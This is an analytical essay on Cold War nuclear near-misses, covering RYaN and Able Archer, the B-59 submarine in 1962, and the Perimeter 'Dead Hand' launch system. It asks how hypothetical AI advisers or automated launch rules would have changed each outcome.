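The Soviet Union already had a partly human, partly computerised system for judging American intentions. The KGB called it RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when the word for "surprise" was added. It was based on the premise that the United States might attack without warning if it ever gained decisive superiority.

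In 1981 Andropov, who then ran the KGB, made watching for signs of such an attack the agency's top priority. Schaefer and colleagues describe a February 1983 telegram that gave the London station seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to identify likely shelters, find out how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people and places involved in nuclear decisions, as well as the heads of churches and banks. By 1986 the catalogue had grown to 292 indicators. Miles lists unusually full car parks at government offices, officials abruptly leaving dinners, the mass slaughter of livestock and the removal of government documents to hardened archives.

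Most of these signs make some sense individually. A government expecting nuclear war would want more donated blood. But hospitals need blood in peacetime too, so an officer who reported a blood drive also had to know how common blood drives were.

Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Headquarters was alarmed by these reports and asked for more. According to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected that their own station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow.

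An officer who has to find something alarming will find it whether or not an attack is coming, so by Bayes' rule his report should barely change the estimated odds of one.

The computer model tracked the balance of power instead. The Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The model scored Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100, and the Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

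| Soviet score, with the United States at 100 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score reported for 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board also repeats a claim, whose source is redacted, that a pre-emptive Soviet attack would follow within weeks. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model or connected it to military operations. The score of 45 dates from 1984, so it cannot explain the alert of November 1983.

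The model could not detect an attack in preparation, but it made one seem plausible. In effect, it gave Moscow a base rate for judging the warnings that officers supplied. A falling score gave Moscow a reason to demand more indicators, which then seemed to confirm what the score implied. Neither the score nor the indicators were independent evidence that the United States wanted war, since both rested on the KGB's premise.

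Miles objects that in 1983 RYaN was little more than a research project. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues that the most basic decisions about it had still not been made. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, thought RYaN was a waste of time. Miles and the Board may partly be describing different things, since the model of the balance of power apparently ran from 1979, while the system for processing indicators was unfinished. If so, people were still interpreting the indicators in November 1983, and biased reporting was a more immediate problem than faulty computing.

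### An AI adviser in Moscow

Suppose KGB headquarters had a working AI adviser in November 1983. It was trained on KGB files up to October, read whatever the stations sent, and could only advise. Would it have corrected the indicators or given them more authority?

A simple AI would have made things worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack in a given week is one in 100,000. Six indicators then appear, each three times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week. If the AI treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and calculates a chance of about one in 137.

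But the indicators were not independent, because the exercises caused troops to arrive by air, staff to put on protective suits and radio traffic patterns to change. Once the AI accounts for the exercises, it should expect the six signs whether or not an attack is coming, and its estimate falls back towards one in 100,000. A competent AI or analyst would have made this correction, which a simple tally of indicators leaves out.

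The correction is limited because an attack hidden behind an exercise would produce the same signs. Soviet planners took that possibility seriously. They had used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the Warsaw Pact's own war games usually had NATO attack straight from a training manoeuvre. An AI trained on those war games would have learned that wars begin with exercises. If it therefore rated an attack ten times as likely during an exercise, its estimate would be one in 10,000. That is still low, but it might not comfort a leader who had expected reassurance.

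The AI could have helped most by noticing which signs of a real attack were missing. Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of the exercise because the National Security Council wanted to signal that it was only a rehearsal. Margaret Thatcher spent two days of the exercise in Bonn. The Pershing IIs had not arrived, and the older Pershings on exercise could fly at most 740 kilometres. Since 1983 the KGB had required its stations to report every two weeks even when they had nothing new. If officers had filled in those reports honestly, an AI could have used them to learn how often each indicator appeared in peacetime.

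An AI adviser would also have had to distrust some of its best sources. The FBI told the Board that American agencies running double agents had sometimes passed on material that might imply plans for a pre-emptive attack. The AI could have treated reports from several such agents as independent confirmation, although the same government was supplying them all.

The system's designers would have had to build in these doubts by recording that the KGB's own instructions distorted the reports, and by questioning Andropov's premise after he had become the country's leader. People in the programme did see part of the problem. In August 1984, nine months after the exercise, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the indicators needed revision and worried about being deceived by them, according to Schaefer and colleagues.

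An AI built on the official premise would probably have given the indicators more authority. The Board suspects that Soviet leaders, most of them trained as engineers, found a numerical model especially credible. A probability from a computer would have hidden how the London station produced its reports. An official who distrusted the station could say so, but would not have known how to begin challenging a figure based on a hundred stations.

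The General Staff had better information, from Rupp's reports and from monitoring NATO's release network. An AI that combined these with the KGB's indicators could have given a calmer and more accurate picture. Its main contribution would have been getting the agencies to share what they knew. If Miles is right that the people who mattered were already calm, the AI would have changed very little.

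### An AI adviser beside Perroots

Suppose Perroots, on the American side, had an AI that read American intelligence reports and recommended a level of readiness. Its data would have included the fact that Able Archer was only an exercise, which no system in Moscow could have confirmed.

That knowledge could easily have misled the AI. Brookings expects its doctrine-trained AI to recommend a nuclear alert because American officials knew they were only exercising and knew that the Soviets knew it too. The AI would therefore have taken real Soviet warheads as a sign that the Soviets were using NATO's exercise as cover for an attack. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the Soviets knew. If some Soviet commanders were unsure whether NATO was only exercising, the warheads were a precaution.

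Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, mistakenly doubted that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea of such a strike was. An AI trained on American files would have known this too. To advise well, it would have had to separate what NATO knew from what Moscow could find out. NATO had announced the exercise, but a country planning a surprise attack would have made the same announcement.

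The choice comes down to four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that Soviet forces are preparing a deliberate attack, and *s* the chance that an American alert would deter it. Let *q* be the chance that they are afraid of an attack themselves, and *r* the chance that an American alert would frighten them into striking first. Leaving aside risks that the alert would not change:

risk of war without an American alert = *p*

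risk of war with an American alert = *p*(1 − *s*) + *qr*

Matching the Soviet alert is safer only if *ps* is greater than *qr*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *p* is one in a thousand, *s* is a half and *r* is one in a hundred.

| Chance that Soviet forces fear an attack (*q*) | Risk without an American alert | Risk with an American alert |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.10% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

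With these figures, matching the alert is more dangerous than not matching it whenever the chance that the Soviets are afraid is above 5%. An AI that considered such fear absurd would have recommended matching the alert, which would have been consistent with its beliefs.

Brookings's prediction therefore holds only if the AI dismisses Soviet fear but takes Soviet aggression seriously. Some American war plans may have reflected those views, but the intelligence analysts dismissed both fear and aggression. They considered the Soviet activity unusual but not militarily significant, so an AI that had learned from them would probably have recommended doing nothing. It would have agreed with Perroots while knowing no more than he did about the danger.

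More information might have made restraint harder. Perroots did not have the full picture of the Soviet alert. An AI that pieced it together in hours instead of weeks would have shown him nuclear weapons moving by helicopter to front-line units, apparently in secret. The Board offers two explanations for the secrecy: Soviet forces were preparing a surprise attack, or they wanted a minimum ability to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. Both explanations predict much the same observations, so analyzing the same sensor data faster could not have shown which was right.

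An AI would have been well suited to the method the Board recommended, in which analysts set out each major explanation, estimate its probability, and estimate the damage if the government wrongly rejected it. American analysts in 1984 had defended a single explanation. An AI could have considered them all and shown Perroots how his choice depended on each. Matching the alert would have been pointless and somewhat risky if Miles is right, and very dangerous if the Board is right. Perroots's advice was sound in both cases. It was wrong only if the Soviet Union was about to attack, and the wider mobilisation that NATO expected before an attack was missing.

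If he had instead followed an AI's advice to match the Soviet alert, American bombers would have gone on real alert, which was not part of Able Archer. An AI in Moscow that had correctly attributed the earlier signs to the exercise would then have seen a sign that the exercise could not explain. It would have been right to raise its estimate of the risk, and Soviet forces might then have raised their readiness again. Both systems could have reasoned sensibly from what they saw and still helped to bring about the danger they were reporting.

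### Software that models an adversary

Language models have revived hopes of working out what an opponent is thinking. The CIA has experimented with a chatbot that simulates conversations with world leaders. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic software reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases, reducing the risk that routine movements would be mistaken for nuclear preparations. Such a tool would have been useful in November 1983, although an opponent's fear is harder to recognise than a routine movement.

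Generative systems can also write out, step by step, what an adversary might do next, which could have helped Perroots. A language model asked to describe the week from Moscow's point of view might have written about a Soviet general who had watched thousands of troops arrive, heard unfamiliar radio messages and remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. Perroots had no guidance that suggested this point of view.

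In Moscow the same ability could have been harmful. A model asked how NATO might attack under cover of an exercise would have described a conventional war, a chemical attack, a request to use nuclear weapons, and a limited strike followed by a general one. That is close to the script of Able Archer, because NATO's planners had designed it as a plausible path to nuclear war. An analyst who saw the real messages follow the generated story day by day might have taken the match as confirmation of an attack, even though it would have shown only that the story and the exercise reflected similar ideas about how such a war would start.

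Training data adds to the problem. Crises that end without war leave fewer records than wars, so a model learns more about escalation than about restraint. Governments also edit the records that remain. According to the National Security Archive, the United States produced a sanitised version of its 1984 estimate on the war scare that omitted every mention of Able Archer and the Soviet reaction. A model trained on that version would not have learned that a NATO exercise could set off a Soviet alert.

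Restraint can be hard to recognise even when an adversary intends it as a message. When Iran fired at an American base in Qatar in 2025, in retaliation for American strikes, it tried to avoid casualties. A system that counted missiles would have recorded an attack, while people who knew the politics could see that Iran wanted to stop there. A language model might also identify that signal if somebody supplied the context, but nobody could check in the middle of a crisis whether its interpretation reflected understanding or was merely plausible.

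Such a model would also be hard to test on the past. Scoring its account of Soviet thinking in November 1983 would require knowing what that thinking was, and Jones and Miles still disagree about it after four decades of declassification. Engineers don't have this problem when they train a classifier to recognize sunlit clouds, because they eventually learn which detections were clouds.

An AI could probably have done more good before the exercise began. With the KGB's list of indicators, it could have checked NATO's plans and flagged anything that matched, such as the new message format, the staged alerts and the dummy warheads. American planners did a little of this when they kept Reagan and Bush out of the exercise, but they did not have the list. Their most likely source for it was Gordievsky's British handlers, who passed only some of his reporting to Washington before he defected in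 1985.

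## Would AI have made submarine B-59 safer in 1962?

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 was deep in the Sargasso Sea with nearly empty batteries, a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow. American ships were dropping explosives around it, which the Americans meant as a signal to surface. The submarine's officers had nobody outside the submarine to consult, whereas officers who doubted a warning in the other incidents could usually telephone another headquarters.

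### The hunt

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet Union planned a naval base. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) puts the warhead's yield at 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. The officers aboard B-59 included its captain, Valentin Savitsky; Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the brigade to which all four submarines belonged; and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer.

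A diesel submarine runs on batteries when it is deep underwater, and its engines need air to recharge them. It can get air on the surface, or just below it through a breathing tube, but both make it easier to find. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) reviews the Russian and American evidence and describes how aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* detected B-59 early on 27 October. Helicopters and three destroyers then joined the hunt.

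*Recollections of Vadim Orlov* gives the best-known description of the hours that followed. Orlov led a team of radio interceptors on board. Only the emergency lights worked. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in the compartments and up to 60°C around the engines, carbon dioxide was close to a deadly level, and officers on duty fainted one after another. The explosions felt to him like being inside a metal barrel that someone was hitting with a sledgehammer. This lasted about four hours.

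On 23 October, Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, had ordered the Navy to signal submarines to surface and identify themselves. Under the procedure quoted by the National Security Archive (2012), a ship would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and the submarine would surface heading east. The signals were practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. John Peterson, an officer on the destroyer *Beale*, later said that his crew resented being limited to these. According to a 2022 press report on the Archive's website, the crew packed real hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which fell apart deep underwater so that the grenades went off beside the hull. Drent notes that grenades held about as much explosive as practice charges, and that the US Navy used both in exercises with its own submarines. American submariners would have known the sound from training.

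### Did Savitsky order the torpedo readied?

In Orlov's account, Savitsky was exhausted and furious that he could not reach the General Staff. He shouted that war might already have started, and ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to prepare it. "We will die but we will sink them all," Orlov remembers him saying. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and surfaced.

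In a 2012 interview (National Security Archive, 2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the crisis later that night, after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, American aircraft flew low over the submarine, and Savitsky concluded that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

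The historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, as summarised by Peace News, includes two more officers who were on board, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov. In its version, Savitsky gave the order twice. Arkhipov mentions no order in his only known public statement, a 1997 talk that the Center for International Maritime Security has republished in translation as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*.

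| Account | When Savitsky gave the order | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov, on board | Underwater | He calmed down, consulted two officers and surfaced |
| Ketov, on another submarine | On the surface | A blocked stairway, then Arkhipov |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov, on board | Underwater, then again on the surface | He changed his mind; later, Arkhipov saw an American apology in signal lamp |
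| Arkhipov, beside Savitsky on the surface | No order mentioned | Savitsky saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |

Nobody in the first three rows saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov at the top of the tower, and Savitsky died without leaving a public account. The commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962. The Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, but they would also have left it out if it had not happened. In 2002, Burr and Blanton reported that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, yet Ketov, one of those commanders, later said that Savitsky had given it. The Archive treats Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation. That reading is generous, because Arkhipov called the newspaper article that first told the story part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

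Accounts differ even on whether American aircraft fired their guns. Arkhipov counted 12 overflights and more than 300 shells. Drent does not believe this because the Tracker aircraft from *Randolph* carried no machine guns. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, finds it easy to believe, having served in an American anti-submarine squadron. Leonenko remembered tracer fire from a Neptune, a different type of aircraft, so Drent's objection does not apply to his account. An American signaller on the destroyer *Cony* recalled the Neptune dropping incendiary devices, which made blinding flashes, to trigger its cameras.

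Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at least once, because three men from his crew say so. How close the crew came to firing it is much less clear. In Ketov's version, the command never reached the torpedo officer, but in Plokhy's, the crew had to close the torpedo-tube doors afterwards.

### Was Arkhipov's part a veto?

In the usual account, a captain could fire only if all three senior officers agreed, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats this account but warns that the details are controversial. Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the Archive's Russian programmes, also says that two other officers had to confirm the order. But Orlov describes a consultation, with no vote and no refusal. In Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a report from a 2002 conference in Havana, Arkhipov tells Savitsky that the condition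 for firing, a ruptured hull, had not been met. A captain could have rejected this argument about the rules.

The rules for using the nuclear torpedo are uncertain. The Archive reports oral instructions that allowed captains to use it if the Americans attacked and pierced the hull. Drent finds it more credible that only the defence minister could authorise its use, as the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi wrote after interviewing the submariners. An incident on B-130, another of the four submarines, supports Drent's view. When its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his torpedoes prepared, the officer guarding the nuclear one told him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did".

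So Moscow may well have had a formal rule requiring its own approval. But enforcing it depended on tired men in submarines that Moscow could hardly contact.

### An AI aboard the submarine

Suppose B-59 had carried an AI adviser that had access to the sonar audio and radio log and could answer Savitsky's questions, but had no control over the torpedo. It would have needed electricity and cooling, and the submarine had almost run out of both. Arkhipov recalled that the machinery broke down in conditions the men could still bear. Even with its own power supply, the AI would have had no more information than the crew about what was happening in Washington and Moscow.

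AI might have helped the crew interpret the explosions by estimating each blast's size and distance from its sound, since practice charges are far smaller than the weapons that sink submarines. But its designers would have needed recordings of American practice charges heard through a submarine's hull. A small charge beside the hull can also be louder than a large one farther away. Orlov remembered a stronger blast just before Savitsky lost his temper, which Drent thinks may have been the same kind of charge dropped from directly overhead. An AI that judged by loudness would have indicated to Savitsky that the attack was getting worse.

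B-59's survival was a better clue to whether war had begun. Suppose, with invented figures, that the last radio news had made Savitsky think there was a 20% chance that it had. In a war, a slow submarine with warships right above it might have had a 5% chance of lasting four hours without serious damage. Without a war, it would almost certainly have lasted. Its survival would then reduce the chance of war from 20% to about 1%. An AI could have made this argument at 50°C, when the officers were struggling to think. The argument would not have been conclusive, because the Americans might have been attacking and missing, or waiting for orders.

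The AI could also have explained how little Moscow's silence meant. Moscow broadcast to the submarines on a fixed schedule, at four in the afternoon local time, so a submarine had to raise an antenna above the water in daylight to listen. At least one captain asked for a night-time broadcast and did not get it. Sending was also difficult. B-36, the third submarine the Americans forced to surface, needed 48 attempts to get one report through after surfacing. A submarine hiding from destroyers would therefore have heard nothing from Moscow, whether or not war had begun. An AI that had learned from the radio log would have given the silence almost no weight. But an AI built to treat lost contact as a sign that headquarters had been destroyed would have made the same mistake as Savitsky.

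An AI might also have misapplied the firing rule. If Savitsky could use the torpedo once the Americans had pierced his hull, an AI checking that condition would have looked for water coming in. B-59 was already leaking because its seals had failed during the voyage. An engineer on board would have known this, but an AI without an up-to-date repair log might have mistaken the leaks for damage from an attack.

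After B-59 surfaced, the AI would have had only seconds to work out what was happening. According to Arkhipov, an aircraft switched on its searchlights one to three seconds before it fired, and Savitsky was too dazzled to understand what was going on. The lights might have dazzled a camera too. If not, the AI could have read the American signal lamp and seen that the shots, or flares, were missing on purpose. An AI that had only microphones inside the hull would have heard gunfire and the captain ordering an emergency dive, as it would have in a real attack.

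Faster communication would have been a drawback here. If Ketov is right, the blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to call Savitsky back. An AI that instantly relayed the captain's orders to the torpedo compartment would have eliminated that delay.

An AI aboard would probably have made the hours underwater somewhat safer, provided its designers knew how American practice charges sounded. It would have been easier to run a few exercises with small charges so that the crew knew what the explosions were like. Sherwin quotes Ketov as saying that a man who had been through such explosions before could go about his business, but that for a beginner it was "a different matter altogether".

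### An AI on the American ships

Berkoff's 1997 thesis puts the AI on the American side. Berkoff thinks it would have compared the Navy's standard anti-submarine procedures with Kennedy's wish to avoid an accidental clash, and simulated how Soviet crews would react. It would then have advised against using even non-lethal charges, against chasing submarines that had turned away from the blockade, and against making submarines surface in front of American ships, which he thinks humiliated their crews. It might also have advised against arming the aircraft with live torpedoes.

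This was good advice, and Berkoff gave it five years before the Havana conference drew wide attention to the nuclear torpedo. But he assumes that Kennedy and McNamara did not know how the Navy was operating, and that the AI would have told them. In fact, McNamara had ordered the signalling, and on 24 October he explained the practice depth charges to Kennedy and his advisers. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wrote that those minutes were "the time of greatest worry to the President". An AI that warned Kennedy about the charges would have described a danger he already feared and had decided to accept.

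Kennedy did not know that the submarines had nuclear weapons. Sherwin writes that nobody in the US government knew, including the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, naval intelligence and the captains doing the chasing. Berkoff seems to contradict this when he says that the admirals hoped to board a submarine and capture a nuclear warhead. The explanation Drent suggests is that officials feared submarines might be smuggling missile warheads to Cuba. They would therefore have had a reason to stop a submarine, without knowing that its nuclear torpedo was a reason to leave it alone.

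An AI trained on US intelligence would probably have judged it possible but unlikely that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, and could hardly have confirmed it. The Soviet navy had been testing such weapons since 1955, and in October 1961 a submarine of B-59's type had fired one with a live warhead. But Soviet submarines had not carried nuclear warheads on operations before, and the Americans had no sensor that could settle the matter. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, US intelligence never detected even the Soviet warheads that were in Cuba for nearly two months.

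Even a small probability should have counted, because the charges achieved so little. The submarines largely ignored them and surfaced when they ran out of air and battery power or their machinery failed. The destroyers could have followed quietly and waited. On 30 October one ship, the *Speed*, reported contact with B-36 without trying the surfacing signals, and B-36 came up the next day with its batteries exhausted. An AI or an admiral could have recommended waiting after comparing the risk of the charges with their benefit, without knowing anything about nuclear torpedoes.

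Quiet pursuit would still have left the crew in the heat and bad air. Only moving the ships back would have let B-59 recharge its batteries undisturbed, but the Navy might then have lost track of an armed submarine near its blockade. Berkoff does not say how his AI would have persuaded the admirals to accept that risk.

The Americans could have used AI for a more ordinary task, identifying sonar contacts. Drent, drawing on a memoir-history by an officer who served on the destroyer *Blandy*, recounts that during the hunt for B-130 the submarine released decoys. *Blandy*'s sonar operators took them for torpedoes, and the captain prepared to fire his own weapons. A good acoustic classifier might have recognised the decoys. This incident, three days after the one involving B-59, is the clearest case of a misread signal in the submarine encounters.

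But a navy that had such software would mainly have used it to find submarines. The Americans needed ships, patrol aircraft and seabed microphones over a huge area to catch the four boats, and their recordings of this type of submarine were poor. Better detection might have forced Ketov's submarine to the surface too, and given the others less chance to take in air and recharge their batteries. An AI that helped the Navy find submarines faster could therefore have put more Soviet captains in Savitsky's position. It would have made the encounter safer only if someone had designed it to be as restrained as Berkoff.

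### An AI in Washington or Moscow

The State Department sent the surfacing procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. It then had to reach the navy, and after that the submarines, which could listen only at certain hours. An AI tracking the message could have shown where it stopped.

The procedure may have reached B-59. The Soviet commanders told interviewers that they never received it, according to the Archive, but Drent writes that Moscow broadcast it on 25 October and that Savitsky had it. Peace News also says that it reached B-59. The captains had a reason to forget the message, because having received it would make their alarm harder to excuse. However, Drent relies partly on a book that he criticises for its invented dialogue.

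If the message failed to arrive, an AI in Moscow could have warned that no submarine had acknowledged it. But acknowledging it would have been risky, because the Americans had been locating the submarines from their short radio transmissions since late September, even without being able to read the messages. Moscow would have done better to move its broadcasts to the night, as its captains had already asked, and to repeat the procedure in every broadcast.

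If the message did arrive, tracking it would not have helped. Savitsky would have known about the signals and still thought he was under attack, either because the blasts felt too strong or because he suspected that war had broken out since the broadcast. The signal was badly designed for that situation because it used explosions to tell a frightened crew that nobody was attacking them. Navies had no agreed way to contact an unknown submarine at the time, and a standard sound that could not be mistaken for a weapon would have been clearer.

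An AI in Washington could have pointed out that handing a note to a ministry did not mean a submarine captain had understood it. American diplomats could then have asked Moscow whether the submarines had the procedure, and the Navy could have held back its charges until the answer came. But any change of orders would have had to reach the destroyers, and Drent describes American naval radio as so overloaded during the crisis that crucial messages did not get to ships at sea.

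### Controlling the weapon

The most effective changes would have been to the torpedo. A lock that opened only with a code from Moscow would have kept Savitsky from firing it in anger, whether or not Arkhipov was on board and whatever anyone believed about the explosions. But a submarine out of contact could not have used the weapon even in a real war, and Soviet commanders who were sending four submarines against a far stronger fleet might not have accepted that.

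Soviet leaders could also have left the warheads at home or called the submarines back. Another submarine, B-75, carried two nuclear torpedoes and had orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons. Moscow recalled it after Kennedy announced the blockade. On 22 October, however, the leadership decided that the four submarines heading for Cuba should continue. An AI adviser in the Kremlin might have objected that this would send nuclear-armed submarines with bad radios towards the US Navy. The leaders already knew about the weapons, and their naval staff could have told them about the radios.

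Orlov himself thinks an accident was more likely than a deliberate launch. Burr and Blanton support this view by citing the naval historian Joseph Bouchard, who notes that an American frigate launched a torpedo by mistake in 1983. Advice about American intentions would not have prevented such an accident, but a physical lock on the warhead might at least have stopped a nuclear explosion. A retired American admiral told Burr that the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons, and *Randolph*'s sister carriers had nuclear depth charges on board.

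B-59's sonar operators heard real ships and real explosions, whereas the Soviet satellites in 1983 gave a false warning of an attack. The submarine's officers did not know whether a war had started, the Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and Moscow could not reach its captain, Savitsky, who had control of the weapon. An AI could have reasoned more clearly than Savitsky did about the situation, but fixing these problems required a working radio link, an agreed signal and a lock on the torpedo.

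## What would automated response have done in each case?

A lock on B-59's torpedo would have moved the decision to fire from the submarine to Moscow, where people would still have made it. With automated response, nobody decides at the time, so the outcome of each incident would have depended on the conditions set in advance.

This section compares two launch rules. Under a *warning rule*, the system launches as soon as it receives a sufficiently convincing early warning of an attack. Under a *detonation rule*, it launches only after sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory and the system can no longer reach the country's leaders. The detonation rule is modeled on Perimeter, a Soviet system often known as the Dead Hand.

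### How Perimeter worked

From the early 1970s the Soviet Union planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Perimeter was a backup in case the first warheads killed everyone who could give the order to retaliate. *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) says Perimeter entered service in January 1985, more than a year after Able Archer, so a replay has to assume it was available earlier than it was.

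Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command, and from Podvig's research. Put together, the steps were roughly these:

1. The leaders switched the system on. In Podvig's account they did this with the preliminary command, which also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch under set conditions.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*
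3. The system tried to contact the political and military leaders. If they were still there, the decision stayed with them.
4. If nobody answered, authority to launch passed to the reserve command post, deep in a protected bunker.
5. The launch order went to command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the country broadcasting the order, and surviving missiles would fire from their silos without any action by their crews.

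*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of the last step that American intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command missile at a test site. The missile relayed it from space to a second missile in Kazakhstan, which launched automatically towards Kamchatka.

The sources disagree about step four. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. But Khodorkovsky reports that Yarynich, Blair's source, later clarified that officers in the bunker made the final decision. Podvig says nobody knows how much freedom those officers had.

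The best document on whether Soviet retaliation was automated is a 1985 memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, a Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry, quoted on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). Belyakov complained that his colleagues were neglecting a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would have switched on in a crisis and told the adversary about. He would hardly have complained if Perimeter had already been running that way. Podvig concluded in 2006 that the Soviet Union never built such a system. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, now says that the system did have an automatic mode in the 1980s but that the Soviet Union did not use it.

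The question came up again in September 2026, when The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) and other outlets reported that Russia had expanded a command bunker in the Urals. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, has written that the system can now retaliate with or without a final human decision. Podvig thinks this matters less than it seems, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little to what an automatic circuit would do. But that is true only if the officer never doubts the light. Nearly all the Soviet command centres that received the mistaken alert order in the 1970s recognised the mistake, which an automatic circuit could not have done.

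The risk also depends on when the leaders switch the system on. Podvig says they would normally have done so only after detecting a missile attack, so it would have been active for perhaps half an hour. Under Belyakov's proposal, it could have been active for an entire crisis, with far more time for something to go wrong.

The United States had a version of the detonation rule that was carried out by people. According to Blair, from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

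### The warning rule

Suppose an AI reads the early-warning data and launches when it judges an attack likely enough, and nobody can stop it. The main design choices are which data it reads and how much evidence it needs to launch.

On 5 October 1960 the alarm over Greenland reached its highest level, but the computer predicted no impact points. A rule tied to the alarm level would have launched unless it also required a predicted impact. In May 1967 a solar storm jammed three radars, so they reported no missiles. A rule that needed a positive detection would have done nothing, but one that treated the loss of three radars as an attack would have started a war.

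In November 1979 and June 1980, the result would have depended on which data the automated system received. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) explains that duty officers outside NORAD had one display with data directly from some of the sensors and another with NORAD's analysis of all of them. A system connected to the sensors would have received no reports of missiles. One connected to NORAD's analysis would have received reports of more than 200 missiles in 1979 and a rapidly growing attack in 1980, and it would have launched unless the AI noticed that the numbers made no sense.

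In September 1983 Petrov's alarm had the highest reliability rating, so a rule that relied on this rating would have launched against the United States because of sunlight on clouds. But according to Podvig, Soviet warning equipment also distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and "a massive launch". A rule that waited for a massive launch would probably have ignored the five missiles Petrov's system reported. It would also have ignored a real attack by five missiles, perhaps aimed at the Soviet leaders.

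A designer could require satellites and radars to agree before an automated system launches. As far as the records show, that would have prevented a launch in all these cases. It would not have been enough in March 1980, because the Soviet missiles fired near the Kuril Islands were real and both kinds of sensor could have confirmed them.

NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months, or about 100,000 over 40 years at the same rate. To keep the chance of an accidental war below 1% over those 40 years, an automated response rule could misfire on no more than about one in ten million of these events. Showing with 95% confidence that it met this standard would take 30 million harmless events without an error, or about 12,000 years of Cold War data. If the rule had fired whenever officers called a threat assessment conference, it would have fired four times in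 those 18 months.

### The detonation rule

None of the false warnings came with a nuclear explosion, so a working rule that required a detonation before launch would not have triggered a launch in any of these cases. The real Soviet procedure also required explosions before a response, and Podvig (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2019) thinks it could probably have absorbed even a small accidental attack without a response.

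Able Archer would not have triggered either rule, since nobody reported missiles and nothing exploded. But under a Soviet warning rule, a false alarm like Petrov's would have been as lethal that week as in September. And if Moscow had activated a detonation rule and notified NATO, as Belyakov later proposed, American officers might have read the notice as a sign that the Soviet Union was about to attack and wanted to deter retaliation. Perroots would then have found it harder to recommend doing nothing.

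| Incident | Warning rule | Detonation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Launches if it relies on the alarm level; not if it needs a predicted impact | No launch |
| Solar storm, 1967 | Launches only if it treats blinded radars as an attack | No launch |
| Test scenario, 1979 | Probably launches if it reads NORAD's analysis; not if it reads the sensors | No launch |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | May launch if it reads NORAD's messages; not if it reads the sensors | No launch |
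| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | Launches if it relies on the reliability rating; probably not if it needs a massive attack | No launch |
| Able Archer, 1983 | No launch, but any false alarm that week could be fatal | No launch |
| B-59, 1962 | No missile warning to act on | No launch by a national system; a local version might fire the torpedo |

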